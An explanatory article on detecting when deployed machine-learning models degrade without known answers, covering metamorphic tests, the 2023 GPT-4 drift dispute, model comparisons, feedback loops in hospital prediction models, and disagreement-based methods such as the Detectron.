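A consistency test does not require knowing the correct answers. The engineer states how the model's outputs for two related inputs should compare, transforms one input to make the other, runs the model on both, and checks whether the outputs compare as expected. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports that three computer scientists proposed it in 1998 and that Meta, NASA and Google have since used it.

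If f is the model and x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, the test has the form Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)), where Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs and Rₒ is the relation that the outputs should then have. For a program that squares numbers, Rᵢ could be x₂ = −x₁ and Rₒ could be that the two outputs are equal. If the program returns 54 for one input and 49 for the other, the tester can tell that at least one output is wrong without knowing the correct square.

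The model that detects a collapsed lung may rely on the chest tube used to treat it. To test this, an engineer can edit the tube out of an X-ray image. The lung is still collapsed, so the model's estimate should hardly change. If it drops from 90% to 20%, the model has been relying on the tube. This test can reveal a defect that the model has had since training.

For tabular data, the hospital can copy a patient's record, raise the creatinine from 150 to 250 micromoles per litre and leave everything else unchanged. The model's estimate of the patient's risk should not fall. A doctor should approve rules like this one, because a wrong rule will produce false alarms even when the model works well.

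*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example with text. GPT-4 had to decide whether a statement about a man playing implied that he was performing. It correctly answered "neutral", meaning that the statement did not settle the matter, since he could have been playing at home. When the researchers' software paraphrased the input, GPT-4 answered that the statement did imply he was performing.

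The hospital can run a consistency test on the records of patients on the wards today, months before anyone could assemble a new set of known answers. The test can therefore cover kinds of patients missing from a frozen set.

### How consistency tests performed on language models

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research and implemented 36 of them. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 on four tasks: answering questions about a text, judging whether one statement follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two people or things in a text are related. Across about 560,000 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 0 to 80% depending on the relation, and GPT-4 had the lowest overall rate, at 14%. These models are old now, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

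The researchers also checked more than 900 violations by hand, and 62% were real errors. The most common cause of false positives was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. In one case, a deliberate misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. Other false positives came from the software that compared the answers. It sometimes treated two ways of saying "unknown" as different, and it counted "son" and "successor" as a violation even though both correctly describe how Charles II was related to Charles I.

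Chance also affected the results. When Cho and colleagues repeated the tests that had failed, 28% failed in all ten runs, but 38% failed in five or fewer. They do not consider this a major concern, but it means that a single violation is a poor reason to raise an alarm.

False positives matter less when a team tracks the failure rate over time, as Terragni recommends. Suppose 18 in 100 tests fail on a healthy model, 11 because of real errors and 7 because of bad transformations or comparisons. If the real errors double, the rate rises to 29 in 100. With 1,000 independent tests, the standard error is 1.2 points, so the rise would be obvious despite the false positives. Terragni suggests starting with five to ten relations and rerunning them whenever the model, its instructions or its use changes.

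### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

In the spring and early summer of 2023, many users believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse. OpenAI denied having degraded it. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm the users' belief. The researchers gave the same questions to the March and June versions, both of which OpenAI still offered to developers.

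In one test, researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. In another test, the researchers gave the models 50 easy programming problems and submitted each response, unedited, to a website that runs and checks code. The share of GPT-4's responses that the site accepted fell from 52% to 10%.

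Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that neither result showed a loss of ability. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". They then tested 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that the model could not rely on shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Neither version was really testing for divisors. The model's usual guess had changed, and its score fell by 95 points because the correct answer to every question in the original test was "prime".

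The programming result had a simpler explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its code. Chat windows use these marks to display code neatly, but the website could not run code that included them, so the check rejected the response whether or not the code inside the marks was right.

Chen and colleagues revised their paper soon afterwards. With the marks removed, the share of GPT-4's programs that passed rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so its code had apparently improved. Chen and colleagues also added composite numbers to the prime test and now gave the March version's accuracy as 84%. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because about two thirds of the composite numbers in the range they used are even or end in 5. A model that recognised only those, and called every other number prime, would also score about 84% on an equal mix of primes and composites.

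The revision added a test whose result is harder to dismiss. It asked how many "happy" numbers, which are defined by repeatedly adding up the squares of a number's digits, lie in a given interval. When the question told the model to think step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its average response shrank from over 2,000 characters to ten. Without that instruction, accuracy rose slightly, from 27% to 32%. The June version had largely stopped writing out its steps when asked, so it had become worse at following instructions, but the test does not show that it could no longer do the arithmetic.

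A check can therefore detect a change in behaviour even when the model has lost no ability. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that such a change can still break a product built on GPT-4. A company whose software directly ran code written by the model would have had a malfunction in June, but it could have fixed this by stripping out the formatting, which is much easier than replacing the model. A test set with a balanced mix of answers, and separate scores for format and content, would have shown from the start whether the model had lost ability or only changed its behaviour.

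### Frozen sets, leaked answers and consistent errors

A frozen test set cannot show that real inputs have changed. When the new geriatric ward raises the model's error rate on actual patients from 7 to 10 in 100, a test set with the old mix of ages will still show 7 in 100. The known answers can also go out of date. If the hospital stops prescribing the drug that harmed older patients' kidneys, the old records will still support a risk of 30%, although the true figure is now 15%. A model that correctly estimates 15% might then do worse on the test than one that still estimates 30%.

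The hospital can add recent cases to deal with this, but the new set needs its own baseline. Running the old and new sets side by side for a few months would show whether a change in the score comes from the model or from the cases.

Test cases can also leak into training data. If the hospital retrains the model on all its past patients, including the 200 in the test, the model may partly memorise their outcomes and score higher without being any better with new patients. The risk is especially high for language models because companies train them on text from the internet, where many test questions are public. Chen and colleagues chose recent programming problems for this reason. Cho and colleagues noticed that models answered surprisingly well when the text was badly garbled, and suspected that the models had seen the original in training. In a presentation, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023)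 listed contamination of this kind among three hard problems in evaluating language models, along with sensitivity to the wording of a question and doubt about whether a test measures what its makers intend.

Consistency tests avoid stale answers, but a model can be consistently wrong. After the laboratory changes its units, a patient with failing kidneys has a creatinine value of 4.0, and the model returns a risk of 2%. If a tester raises the value to 5.0, the model may return 2% again. The risk has not fallen, so the model passes the test even though it misses every such patient. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, the relation held in about 27% of all tests even though the model's original answer did not match the known one. Only about a quarter of the tests that began with a wrong answer violated the relation, since a model that misunderstands a question will often misunderstand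 its paraphrase in the same way.

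## Retraining on newer or independent data and comparing the models

A model trained on other data may not share the deployed model's consistent errors, so engineers can look for cases where the two models' outputs differ.

Suppose that at the end of last year the invented hospital stopped prescribing the drug that harmed older patients' kidneys. Its engineers train a comparison model on patients from January to June, using the same software and settings so that only the data differ. They then run both models on July's patients, who were not in either model's training data. Banks call the deployed model the champion and the comparison model the challenger, and some supervisors' rules cover such benchmark models.

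If the hospital already knows what happened to 400 of July's patients, it can compare the two models' accuracy. Suppose the comparison model is right and the deployed model wrong about 30 of them, and the reverse is true of 10. By McNemar's test, two equally good models would produce a result at least this lopsided in the comparison model's favor about 0.1% of the time. The deployed model is almost certainly now less accurate than the comparison model.

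The engineers should also check whether the predicted risks match the outcomes, not only whether the model ranks patients correctly. Now that the hospital has dropped the drug, the deployed model still correctly ranks older patients above younger ones, but it puts the older patients' risk at 30% when it is actually 15%. The inflated figure is high enough to trigger an alert, so the wards get many needless alerts.

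If the outcomes are still unknown, the engineers can only count how often the models disagree. When two models disagree about whether a patient will develop the injury, exactly one of them is wrong. So their error rates can't differ by more than the disagreement rate, and the two error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate. If the models disagree on 30% of patients, and the comparison model is wrong about 10%, the deployed model must be wrong about at least 20%. A low disagreement rate is less informative, because both models may be making the same mistakes.

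### Choosing the alternative data

Newer data from the same hospital can reveal that conditions have changed, but they may have the same defect as the old data. If the hospital's X-rays of collapsed lungs have always shown chest tubes, a model trained on this year's images will rely on the tubes too. Images from a hospital that takes X-rays before treatment would be more useful. But two hospitals may also differ in their patients and treatments, so their models can give different predictions even if each works well at its own hospital.

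Retraining on newer data detects some faults in the data feed better than others. When the laboratory changes its units, a comparison model trained after the change learns the new scale and clearly outperforms the deployed model. But suppose a broken machine reports the same creatinine value for everyone. The deployed model's accuracy falls from 90% to 76%, and a model trained on the broken data reaches only 78%, because retraining cannot recover the missing information. The two-point gap looks harmless, and the engineers would notice the fault only if they also compared both scores with the original 90%.

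### Paired learners

Bach and Maloof (2008), in *Paired learners for concept drift*, turned this kind of comparison into a continuous check. Their method uses two models that keep learning as new cases arrive. The stable learner uses all of its experience, while the reactive learner uses only a short, recent window of cases. In outline, a program repeats these steps:

1. Both learners predict the answer for the next case.
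2. When the correct answer arrives, the program records a 1 if the reactive learner was right and the stable learner was wrong. Otherwise it records a 0.
3. The program adds up the records for the cases in the window.
4. If the total passes a threshold, the program replaces the stable learner with a copy of the reactive one and clears the records.
5. Both learners train on the new case, and the reactive learner drops the oldest case in its window.

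Only the stable learner's predictions are used, because it has seen more cases and is normally better. If the reactive learner is repeatedly right on cases the stable learner gets wrong, the older cases have probably become misleading. A hospital that is not allowed to change its approved model while it is in use could freeze that model, use it as the stable learner, and treat step 4 only as an alarm.

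The threshold has to be high enough that chance alone rarely sets off the alarm. Suppose the stable learner is wrong about 10% of cases and the reactive learner about 20%, and their errors are independent. The reactive learner will then be right where the stable one is wrong in 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%, of cases, which is an average of 4 in a window of 50. If a change raises the stable learner's error rate to 30%, and the reactive learner has adapted and is back at 20%, this will happen in 24% of cases, or 12 in 50. An alarm set at nine such cases would go off in just under 2% of windows before the change and about 88% afterwards. But the program checks after every case, so even a model that is working properly would set off some false alarms over several months. Real learners also tend to get the same cases wrong, which makes alarms less frequent both before and after the change.

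A short window is better for detecting sudden, large changes, and a long one for small changes that last. If the hospital learns the outcomes of 50 patients a day, a window of 50 cases reflects a change within a day. But only about seven of those patients will have developed kidney injury, too few to learn from, so the reactive learner will make many mistakes of its own. A window of 5,000 cases includes about 700 injuries but covers 100 days. A month after a change, 70% of the window still dates from before it, so the reactive learner makes many of the same mistakes as the stable one.

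Bach and Maloof tested the method on two artificial problems and on real data on meeting scheduling, electricity prices and malicious software. It performed as well as or better than methods that needed more time and memory. These results show that the pair of models keeps predicting well when conditions change, but they are only indirect evidence of how often the alarm is correct.

DriftSurf, a later method by Tahmasbi and Jothimurugesan, deals with false alarms by adding a trial period. When a very sensitive detector finds possible drift, the program compares a new model with the old one for a while before choosing which to keep. Because a false alarm leads only to a short trial, the detector can be sensitive enough to catch more real changes.

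### Retraining noise

Two models can give different outputs even if they were trained on the same data. Training often starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in random order, so each run produces a slightly different model. To measure these differences, called retraining noise, engineers retrain the model several times on the original data, using a different seed (the number that determines the random choices) each time.

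Suppose the hospital retrains the model ten times on the old data and runs all ten versions on 1,000 recent patients. On average, they disagree with the deployed model on 8% of patients, and the highest figure is 11%. The engineers then train a comparison model on this year's data, and it disagrees with the deployed model on 11% of patients. Those 110 patients would get a different decision, but one of the ten models retrained on the old data differed from the deployed model just as much.

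If the new data made no difference, the comparison model would be like an eleventh retrained model. It would have one of the two highest disagreement rates 2 times in 11, or 18% of the time, so a disagreement rate of 11% proves little. It would have the highest rate of all 11 models 9% of the time. Ten retrained models are therefore too few to establish a small difference. If the comparison model disagreed about 25% of patients, though, a gap that large would be hard to explain by chance.

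Looking at which patients the models disagree about also helps to separate noise from real differences in the data. Disagreements caused by noise mostly involve patients near the cut-off, such as a patient whom one model puts at 19% and the other at 21%. A real difference is more likely if one model puts a patient at 5% and the other at 60%, or if most of the disagreements concern older patients.

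Changing only the seed can underestimate the noise. Logistic regression, a simple and common method in medicine, gives practically the same model whatever the seed, but it would give a somewhat different model if the hospital had admitted different patients from the same population. A comparison model always learns from different patients, so the engineers should allow for this variation too. One way is bootstrapping, in which they draw many random samples of patients from the original data, allowing repeats within each sample, and train a model on each one.

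Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, used bootstrapping to measure self-consistency, the probability that two independently retrained models give the same answer for a person. If nine of ten models predict an injury, 9 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so self-consistency is 80%. If eight of ten do, 16 pairs disagree and self-consistency is 64%. They counted a person's predictions as unstable if self-consistency ever dropped below 75%. Average self-consistency across everyone equals 100% minus the average disagreement rate between pairs.

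The amount of training data also matters. A model trained on six months of patient data will differ from one trained on five years of it, even if nothing has changed in the meantime. A fair test would therefore also retrain the model on random samples of the old data that are the same size as the new dataset.

Bilionis and colleagues included a control of this kind. They divided data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes into six batches by date and used it to predict which weeks would bring repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. After each batch, they retrained a model on all the data so far, on the latest batch alone, or on a random sample of all earlier data, with the sample about the size of an average batch. They also kept one model unchanged.

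The models trained on all the data and on the random samples performed about equally well. Those trained on the latest batch performed worse and less consistently, and they widened the gaps between groups of patients. The smaller amount of data can't explain this, because the random samples were about as small. A single period may be a poor guide to the next one. A comparison model trained only on the latest data can therefore be unreliable and disagree with a model that is working properly.

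Keeping the original model was not always the worst choice, so an old model is not necessarily a bad one. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* lists the threshold for retraining among the questions researchers still need to answer.

### Google Flu Trends

A comparison model can be much simpler than the deployed one. In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used internet searches to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. Google hoped to provide this information sooner than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose official figures relied on doctors' reports and took about two weeks to appear.

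Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised the model. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates rose to about twice the CDC's. David Lazer and colleagues found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

They also built a comparison model that used old CDC figures and the time of year to estimate the current level of flu. Its average error was 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's model, so extrapolating from the reports that Google was trying to beat would have given more accurate estimates. A model that combined the searches with the CDC figures did best, with an average error of 0.23 points, so the searches still contained useful information.

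Google could have found the errors by waiting two weeks and checking its estimates against the official figures. But comparing the models also showed that the errors were large enough to make the service worse than a simple alternative.

The simple model was also a good check because it used doctors' reports instead of search data. Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting additional search terms, had altered what people searched for. Those changes could also have distorted a second model trained on searches, but they could not affect doctors' reports. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

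### When the deployed model shapes the new data

Comparing models is most likely to mislead when the deployed model has influenced the outcomes in the new data. For example, suppose that 40 of 100 patients with a certain pattern of test results would develop kidney injury without intervention. The model raises an alert for all 100, and doctors prevent 24 of the injuries. The records then show 16 injuries and 84 apparent false alarms, although 24 of those alarms were correct.

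A comparison model trained on these records assigns the pattern a risk of 16%, which is too low for an alert. The engineers then test both models on new patients from the same wards, where doctors are still acting on the alerts. Again, about 16% of patients with the pattern develop the injury, so the comparison model looks accurate and the deployed model, which predicts 40%, seems to overestimate the risk. If the hospital switches models, the alerts for these patients stop and their injury rate returns to 40%. Collecting more data would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong conclusion.

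This applies mainly to models that predict something doctors can still prevent. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) point out in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* that treatment can't change a diagnosis that was already true when the model made it. A lung that has collapsed by the time of the X-ray will still be recorded as collapsed, whatever the doctors do next.

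A model can also make its own predictions come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps decide which patients with failing lungs should go on a machine that adds oxygen to their blood. Doctors don't offer the machine to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model gives patients who have had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. A model retrained on these records puts their chance at zero. Even if the treatment has since improved, the hospital has no data that would show it.

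In this case the comparison model makes the same predictions as the deployed one, and both match the records, so the comparison doesn't reveal the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses models like this, whose use harms patients while their measured performance stays good. It also finds that a model may appear to get worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones because its use has helped patients. A hospital therefore can't tell from the trend in measured accuracy alone whether a model is helping or harming patients.

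The same thing can happen outside medicine. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis which found that when the property website Zillow overestimated house prices, its estimates pushed up actual prices. A comparison model trained on the resulting sales would treat the inflated prices as correct. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies models whose outputs end up in later training data, as happens when people post generated text and images online. In such cases, retraining can make a model both more useful and more biased, so a higher score for the new model doesn't rule out a growing defect.

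### How large the effect is in simulations

Vaid and colleagues used the records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate the effect of prevented outcomes. In one experiment, they divided the Boston data into ten periods. They trained a model on one period to predict deaths and simulated its use in the next. For a chosen share of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, they changed the outcome to survival, as if doctors had acted on the warning. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

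The researchers adjusted each model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it correctly raised no alarm. When the warnings prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, specificity was 27% after one round of retraining, compared with 44% for a model whose use had changed nothing, so 73 of every 100 survivors would get a false alarm instead of 56. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), the published version of the study, reports a relative loss of specificity of 9% to 39% after one retraining.

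Raising the share of prevented deaths from 5% to 50% increased the average loss of specificity over all rounds only from 20% to 31%. This suggests that something other than prevented deaths contributed to the loss at the lower rate, perhaps deaths from neglect. The simulation assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe died because staff neglected them. These deaths are hard to predict, so a model that has to catch 90% of deaths must raise many more alarms to include them.

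Using one model can also distort the training data for another. In a second experiment, doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, and researchers then trained a new model to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. Preventing half of the correctly predicted injuries removed 185 deaths from the records. The new model's specificity fell by 8 to 15%, depending on how often the first model's warnings worked. A comparison model can therefore learn from distorted data even if the model it is meant to check has never been used.

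Adam and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which a model's false alarms become real outcomes. For example, staff may stop treating a patient because the model wrongly predicted death. They used about 31,000 intensive-care records to train a model that predicts death within 48 hours, then updated it every year. They assumed the worst case, in which every patient the model wrongly flagged died.

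The models got worse over the years, and those that started with more false alarms declined faster. A cut-off chosen for the best initial balance between missed deaths and false alarms wrongly flagged 19% of survivors. A more cautious cut-off, which wrongly flagged 9%, performed better on average after the first few years. More complex models also declined faster when the false alarm rate was 20%, because they were better at learning the incorrect outcomes. A team that measured performance against the recorded outcomes could miss the decline, because the records would increasingly match the model's predictions.

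Frequent updates did no more damage than occasional ones when the researchers kept all the old data and added the new. They were clearly worse when the researchers used a sliding window that discarded old data, because distorted cases soon made up a larger share of the training data. The reactive learner in Bach and Maloof's method uses this kind of window. A short window helps it detect changes in the world but also makes it more vulnerable to data that the deployed model has distorted.

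The effect may be smaller in practice. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, a model that has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020, in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. They surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts to choose realistic settings for a simulation. In the simulation that best matched their findings, the alerts prevented about 10% of the outcomes. Each retraining lowered the model's AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time.

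By comparison, Vaid and colleagues found that AUROC fell by 9.5% after one retraining, although they assumed that warnings prevented only 5% of deaths. The two simulations used different patients and assumptions, so a hospital can't use either figure as an estimate for its own model. It would have to find out how often its staff act on alerts and how often that helps.

### Getting data that the model has not affected

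The simplest remedy is to leave out the affected patients. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, dropping every patient the model had flagged worked best on the intensive-care data. The researchers also tried three more selective methods, meant to pick out only the incorrect outcomes in a set of credit records, but none did better than chance.

Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate may reduce the damage, but this creates another problem. In the kidney example, it would remove 84 of the 100 flagged patients and leave only the 16 who developed an injury. A model trained on the remaining data could learn that the pattern nearly always leads to injury. These data would also be useless for testing the deployed model, since every remaining alert would be correct. Vaid and colleagues also tried giving the model data on which patients' care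 had changed because of a prediction, but this did not fully restore its performance either.

A more reliable option is to withhold the model's output for some patients chosen at random. Doctors treat these controls as they would have without the model, so the patients' outcomes show whether its predictions were right. In the kidney example, 50 control patients with the dangerous pattern would probably be enough, because about 20 would develop the injury, far more than the eight the comparison model would predict. Testing the models takes far fewer control patients than training a new one, so the hospital could use the controls only for testing.

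But withholding alerts can harm people. If alerts prevent 24 injuries in 100 such patients, withholding them from 50 would lead to about 12 more injuries. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) note in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that the ethical problem grows once a model has become part of standard care. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole wards or hospitals to work with or without the model, but such trials are expensive and can take years. A hospital that has never used the model could provide data unaffected by it without withholding anything, although its patients and treatments may differ.

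Ansari and colleagues instead propose a calculation that corrects for prevented outcomes. In their simulation, the model did not change, but a 16-percentage-point increase in the share of patients receiving treatment made its uncorrected precision (the share of its alerts that are correct) appear about 65% lower than it was.

Their correction for precision is:

true precision = P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

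Here P(D | A) is the share of patients with an alert who had the outcome, P(A) is the share of all patients with an alert, and CE is the change the model caused in the overall rate of the outcome. Suppose the 100 patients with alerts are among 1,000 on the wards. The recorded injury rate among those with alerts is 16%, and the model prevented 24 injuries, so CE is −24/1,000, or −0.024. The formula gives the correct precision, 0.16 + 0.024/0.10, or 40%.

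The hospital can't count prevented injuries, so it must estimate them from the effect of the treatment. If doctors treat 60 more patients per 1,000 than before, and treatment lowers a patient's risk by 40 percentage points, the model has prevented 24 injuries. But if the hospital underestimates this reduction as 20 points, it will estimate a precision of 28% and may wrongly conclude that the model has got worse. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, and it works only for yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient. In simulations that met these conditions, the corrected figures stayed close to the true ones.

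## Retraining to test outputs that have no known answers

The disagreement rate between two models limits how far apart their error rates can be, even when nobody yet knows which of July's patients will develop kidney injury. But it doesn't show how often either model is wrong. Two models that are each wrong about 10% of patients could disagree about no patients, if they make the same mistakes, or about 20%, if they are wrong about different patients. For many neural networks, though, the disagreement rate is close to the error rate. Engineers can then use retraining noise, which is a nuisance when they look for changes in the data, to estimate how often a model is wrong.

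In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained 100 networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. The networks had the same design and 10,000 training photographs, and differed only in the random numbers they started from. On new photographs, they were wrong 33.7% of the time on average, and pairs of them disagreed 30.7% of the time. When the two networks in a pair also had different training photographs, the error rate was 33.6% and the disagreement rate was 34.8%. Counting disagreements doesn't require knowing what the new photographs show.

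### Why disagreement can match the error rate

The two rates are equal on average if the retrained models are well calibrated as a group. Suppose the hospital retrains its kidney model many times from different random starts, and let q be the share of these models that predict injury for a given patient. The group is well calibrated if, among all patients with the same q, the share who develop the injury is also q.

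If 90% of the models predict injury for each patient in a group, two models picked at random disagree about a given patient 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If 90% of these patients do develop the injury, a model picked at random also has an error rate of 18%, because it misses the injury in 9% of the group (0.9 × 0.1) and wrongly predicts it in another 9% (0.1 × 0.9). More generally, if a fraction q of the models predict injury for each patient in a group and the same fraction of those patients develop it, both rates are 2q(1 − q). When this holds for every group, the rates are also equal across all patients.

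The disagreement rate no longer matches the error rate if the group is badly calibrated. Suppose something changes at the hospital and only 70% of these patients now develop the injury. The models make the same predictions as before, so they still disagree 18% of the time, but their error rate is now 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 34%.

Jiang and colleagues also tested networks on kinds of pictures they had not trained on, such as cartoons for a network trained on photographs. When the networks had first learned from a large general collection of images, the two rates roughly matched in all but three of the twelve combinations of training and test pictures. One exception was training on photographs and testing on sketches.

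*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) reports a more basic problem. The more the networks in a group disagree, the worse their calibration tends to be, even on data like those they trained on. The estimate is therefore least reliable when the model is doing badly. Engineers can check the calibration on new data only by getting the correct answers, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. If disagreement among the hospital's retrained models rises from 8% to 20%, the engineers have good reason to investigate, but they can't conclude that the model is wrong about 20% of patients.

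### Training models to disagree

Models that differ only by chance may not differ much on the inputs that matter. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) describes the Detectron, a test in which engineers train models to contradict the deployed one on new inputs. The test measures how easily they can do this without making the models worse on the old inputs.

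Suppose the hospital wants to check its model on 20 new patients whose outcomes are unknown. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a copy of the deployed model to keep giving correct answers on the original training data while giving a different answer from the deployed model on as many of the 20 new patients as possible.
2. Set aside the patients on whom the copy disagreed, and train another copy to disagree on the rest. Stop after five copies, or earlier if no patients are left.
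3. Record the share of the 20 patients on whom at least one copy disagreed.
4. Do the same with 20 familiar patients, drawn at random from old records that the deployed model didn't train on. Repeat this 100 times with different random samples.
5. Raise an alarm if the share for the new patients is higher than in 95% of the familiar samples.

Suppose the copies disagree on at most six of the 20 familiar patients in 95 of the 100 rounds. If they disagree on 14 of the new patients, the alarm goes off. The 100 rounds need only old data, so the engineers can run them before the model goes into use.

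The laboratory's change of units shows why this can work. Every new patient has a creatinine value far below any in the training records, so a retrained copy of the model can classify all of them as high-risk without getting any training patient wrong. But when a patient resembles many in the training data, a copy that changes its answer for that patient will usually get some of the others wrong.

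### The combined loss

The Detectron puts both aims, accuracy on the old data and disagreement on the new, into a single loss. Let P be the original training data, Q the new inputs, f the deployed model and g the copy. The loss is:

L = [ Σ over P of ℓ(g(x), y) + λ × Σ over Q of ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)) ] / (|P| + |Q|)

The first sum is the ordinary training loss. For each training patient, ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that g gives to the correct answer y, so it is small when g is confident and right. The second sum encourages g to disagree with f. For a yes-or-no question, ℓ̃ is the negative logarithm of the probability that g gives to the answer f did not choose. With more than two possible answers, ℓ̃ is the average of this quantity over all the answers f did not choose.

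The weight λ sets how much disagreement counts compared with accuracy. Ginsberg and colleagues set it to 1/(|Q| + 1), which is 1/21 for 20 new patients. Suppose g gets one point for each training patient it classifies correctly and 1/21 of a point for each new patient on whom it disagrees with f. Disagreeing on all 20 adds 20/21 of a point, slightly less than the point for one correct answer on the training data, so g can never raise its score by getting even one more training patient wrong in order to disagree on the new ones.

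This argument is only approximate, because the real loss depends on probabilities rather than whole points. As a further safeguard, the researchers stopped training a copy if its performance on other familiar data fell more than 5% below the deployed model's.

The Detectron trains the copies on all 20 new patients and counts disagreements on the same 20. Training on ten and counting disagreements on the other ten would show whether the copies had learned something general or only memorised the patients, but ten patients are too few for a reliable count. The Detectron instead uses the familiar samples to measure how much disagreement memorising alone can produce.

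### How many changes the Detectron catches

Ginsberg and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which a change of source was known to make a model less accurate. The first contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue, in which the model detects cancer that has spread. The new images came from a different hospital. The second contains heart patients' records from several countries. The third is CIFAR-10.1, a set of small photographs that researchers collected to resemble an older set as closely as possible.

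The table gives the share of 100 random samples in which the Detectron raised an alarm when its false alarm rate was 5%. The figures in brackets are for the best of seven rival methods in each case.

| New data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 96% (89%) |
| Heart patients | 24% (15%) | 57% (51%) | 82% (98%) |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 37% (33%) | 54% (52%) | 83% (74%) |

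With ten tissue images, the Detectron had more than double the detection power of the best competing method. On CIFAR-10.1, where the change is subtle, it failed to detect the change in nearly two thirds of the ten-image samples and was barely better than the best competing method. These comparisons somewhat understate the Detectron's advantage, since a different competing method did best on each dataset and a hospital would not know in advance which to choose.

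A second version of the test measures the uncertainty of the combined prediction of the deployed model and its copies, instead of counting disagreements. It did about as well on the images and better on the heart patients, where it caught 45% of samples of ten and all samples of 50. The count is easier to interpret. The inputs on which the copies disagreed first tended to be ones the deployed model had got wrong, so they are a good place for an engineer to start looking.

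All three changes were harmful, so these results don't show how often the Detectron would raise an alarm after a harmless change. Unnecessary alarms matter because, as Ginsberg and colleagues point out, a hospital's patients may get worse care if the test leads it to reject a model that other hospitals use.

### Where training to disagree goes wrong

The calibration rounds can require up to 500 training runs (100 rounds of up to five copies), and each new batch of patients can require up to five more. Each run can be brief because the copy starts from the deployed model. In one experiment, training on ten small batches was enough to separate new photographs from familiar ones almost perfectly when the test had 100 of each. Training for much longer made the test worse, because the copies eventually learned to disagree on familiar photographs as much as on new ones.

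The test may miss a harmful change if the model is so flexible that the training data hardly constrain it. Copies of such a model can disagree on familiar patients almost as easily as on new ones.

Some models are too rigid instead. In *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to models that keep learning as data arrive. They split each batch of new data into two consecutive parts and made two copies of a group of 100 models. They trained one copy to disagree on the first part and the other to disagree on the second, then compared the results. If the data changed between the two parts, the copies should show different patterns of disagreement.

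On one artificial data stream with sudden changes, groups of small neural networks detected a change after 490 cases on average and raised no false alarms. Groups of decision trees took 2,000 cases and raised 18 false alarms. Two methods that used the correct answers detected the changes after about 60 cases. The decision trees are difficult to train to disagree because they learn mainly by growing new branches and seldom revise old ones. The Detectron worked with decision trees on the heart patients, but those trees learned from a whole dataset at once, so the problem seems to be this way of learning rather than decision trees in general.

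### Sampling instead of retraining

The Detectron also needs the original training data for every check, and privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping patients' records for this purpose. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* describes D3M, a method that needs neither the training data nor retraining once the model is in use.

A neural network typically turns an input into a list of features, and its last layer turns those features into a score for each possible answer. In D3M, the last layer instead produces a bell curve of plausible values for each score. Averaging over the curves gives the model's normal prediction. Drawing random values from them gives the predictions of slightly different models that would also fit the training data.

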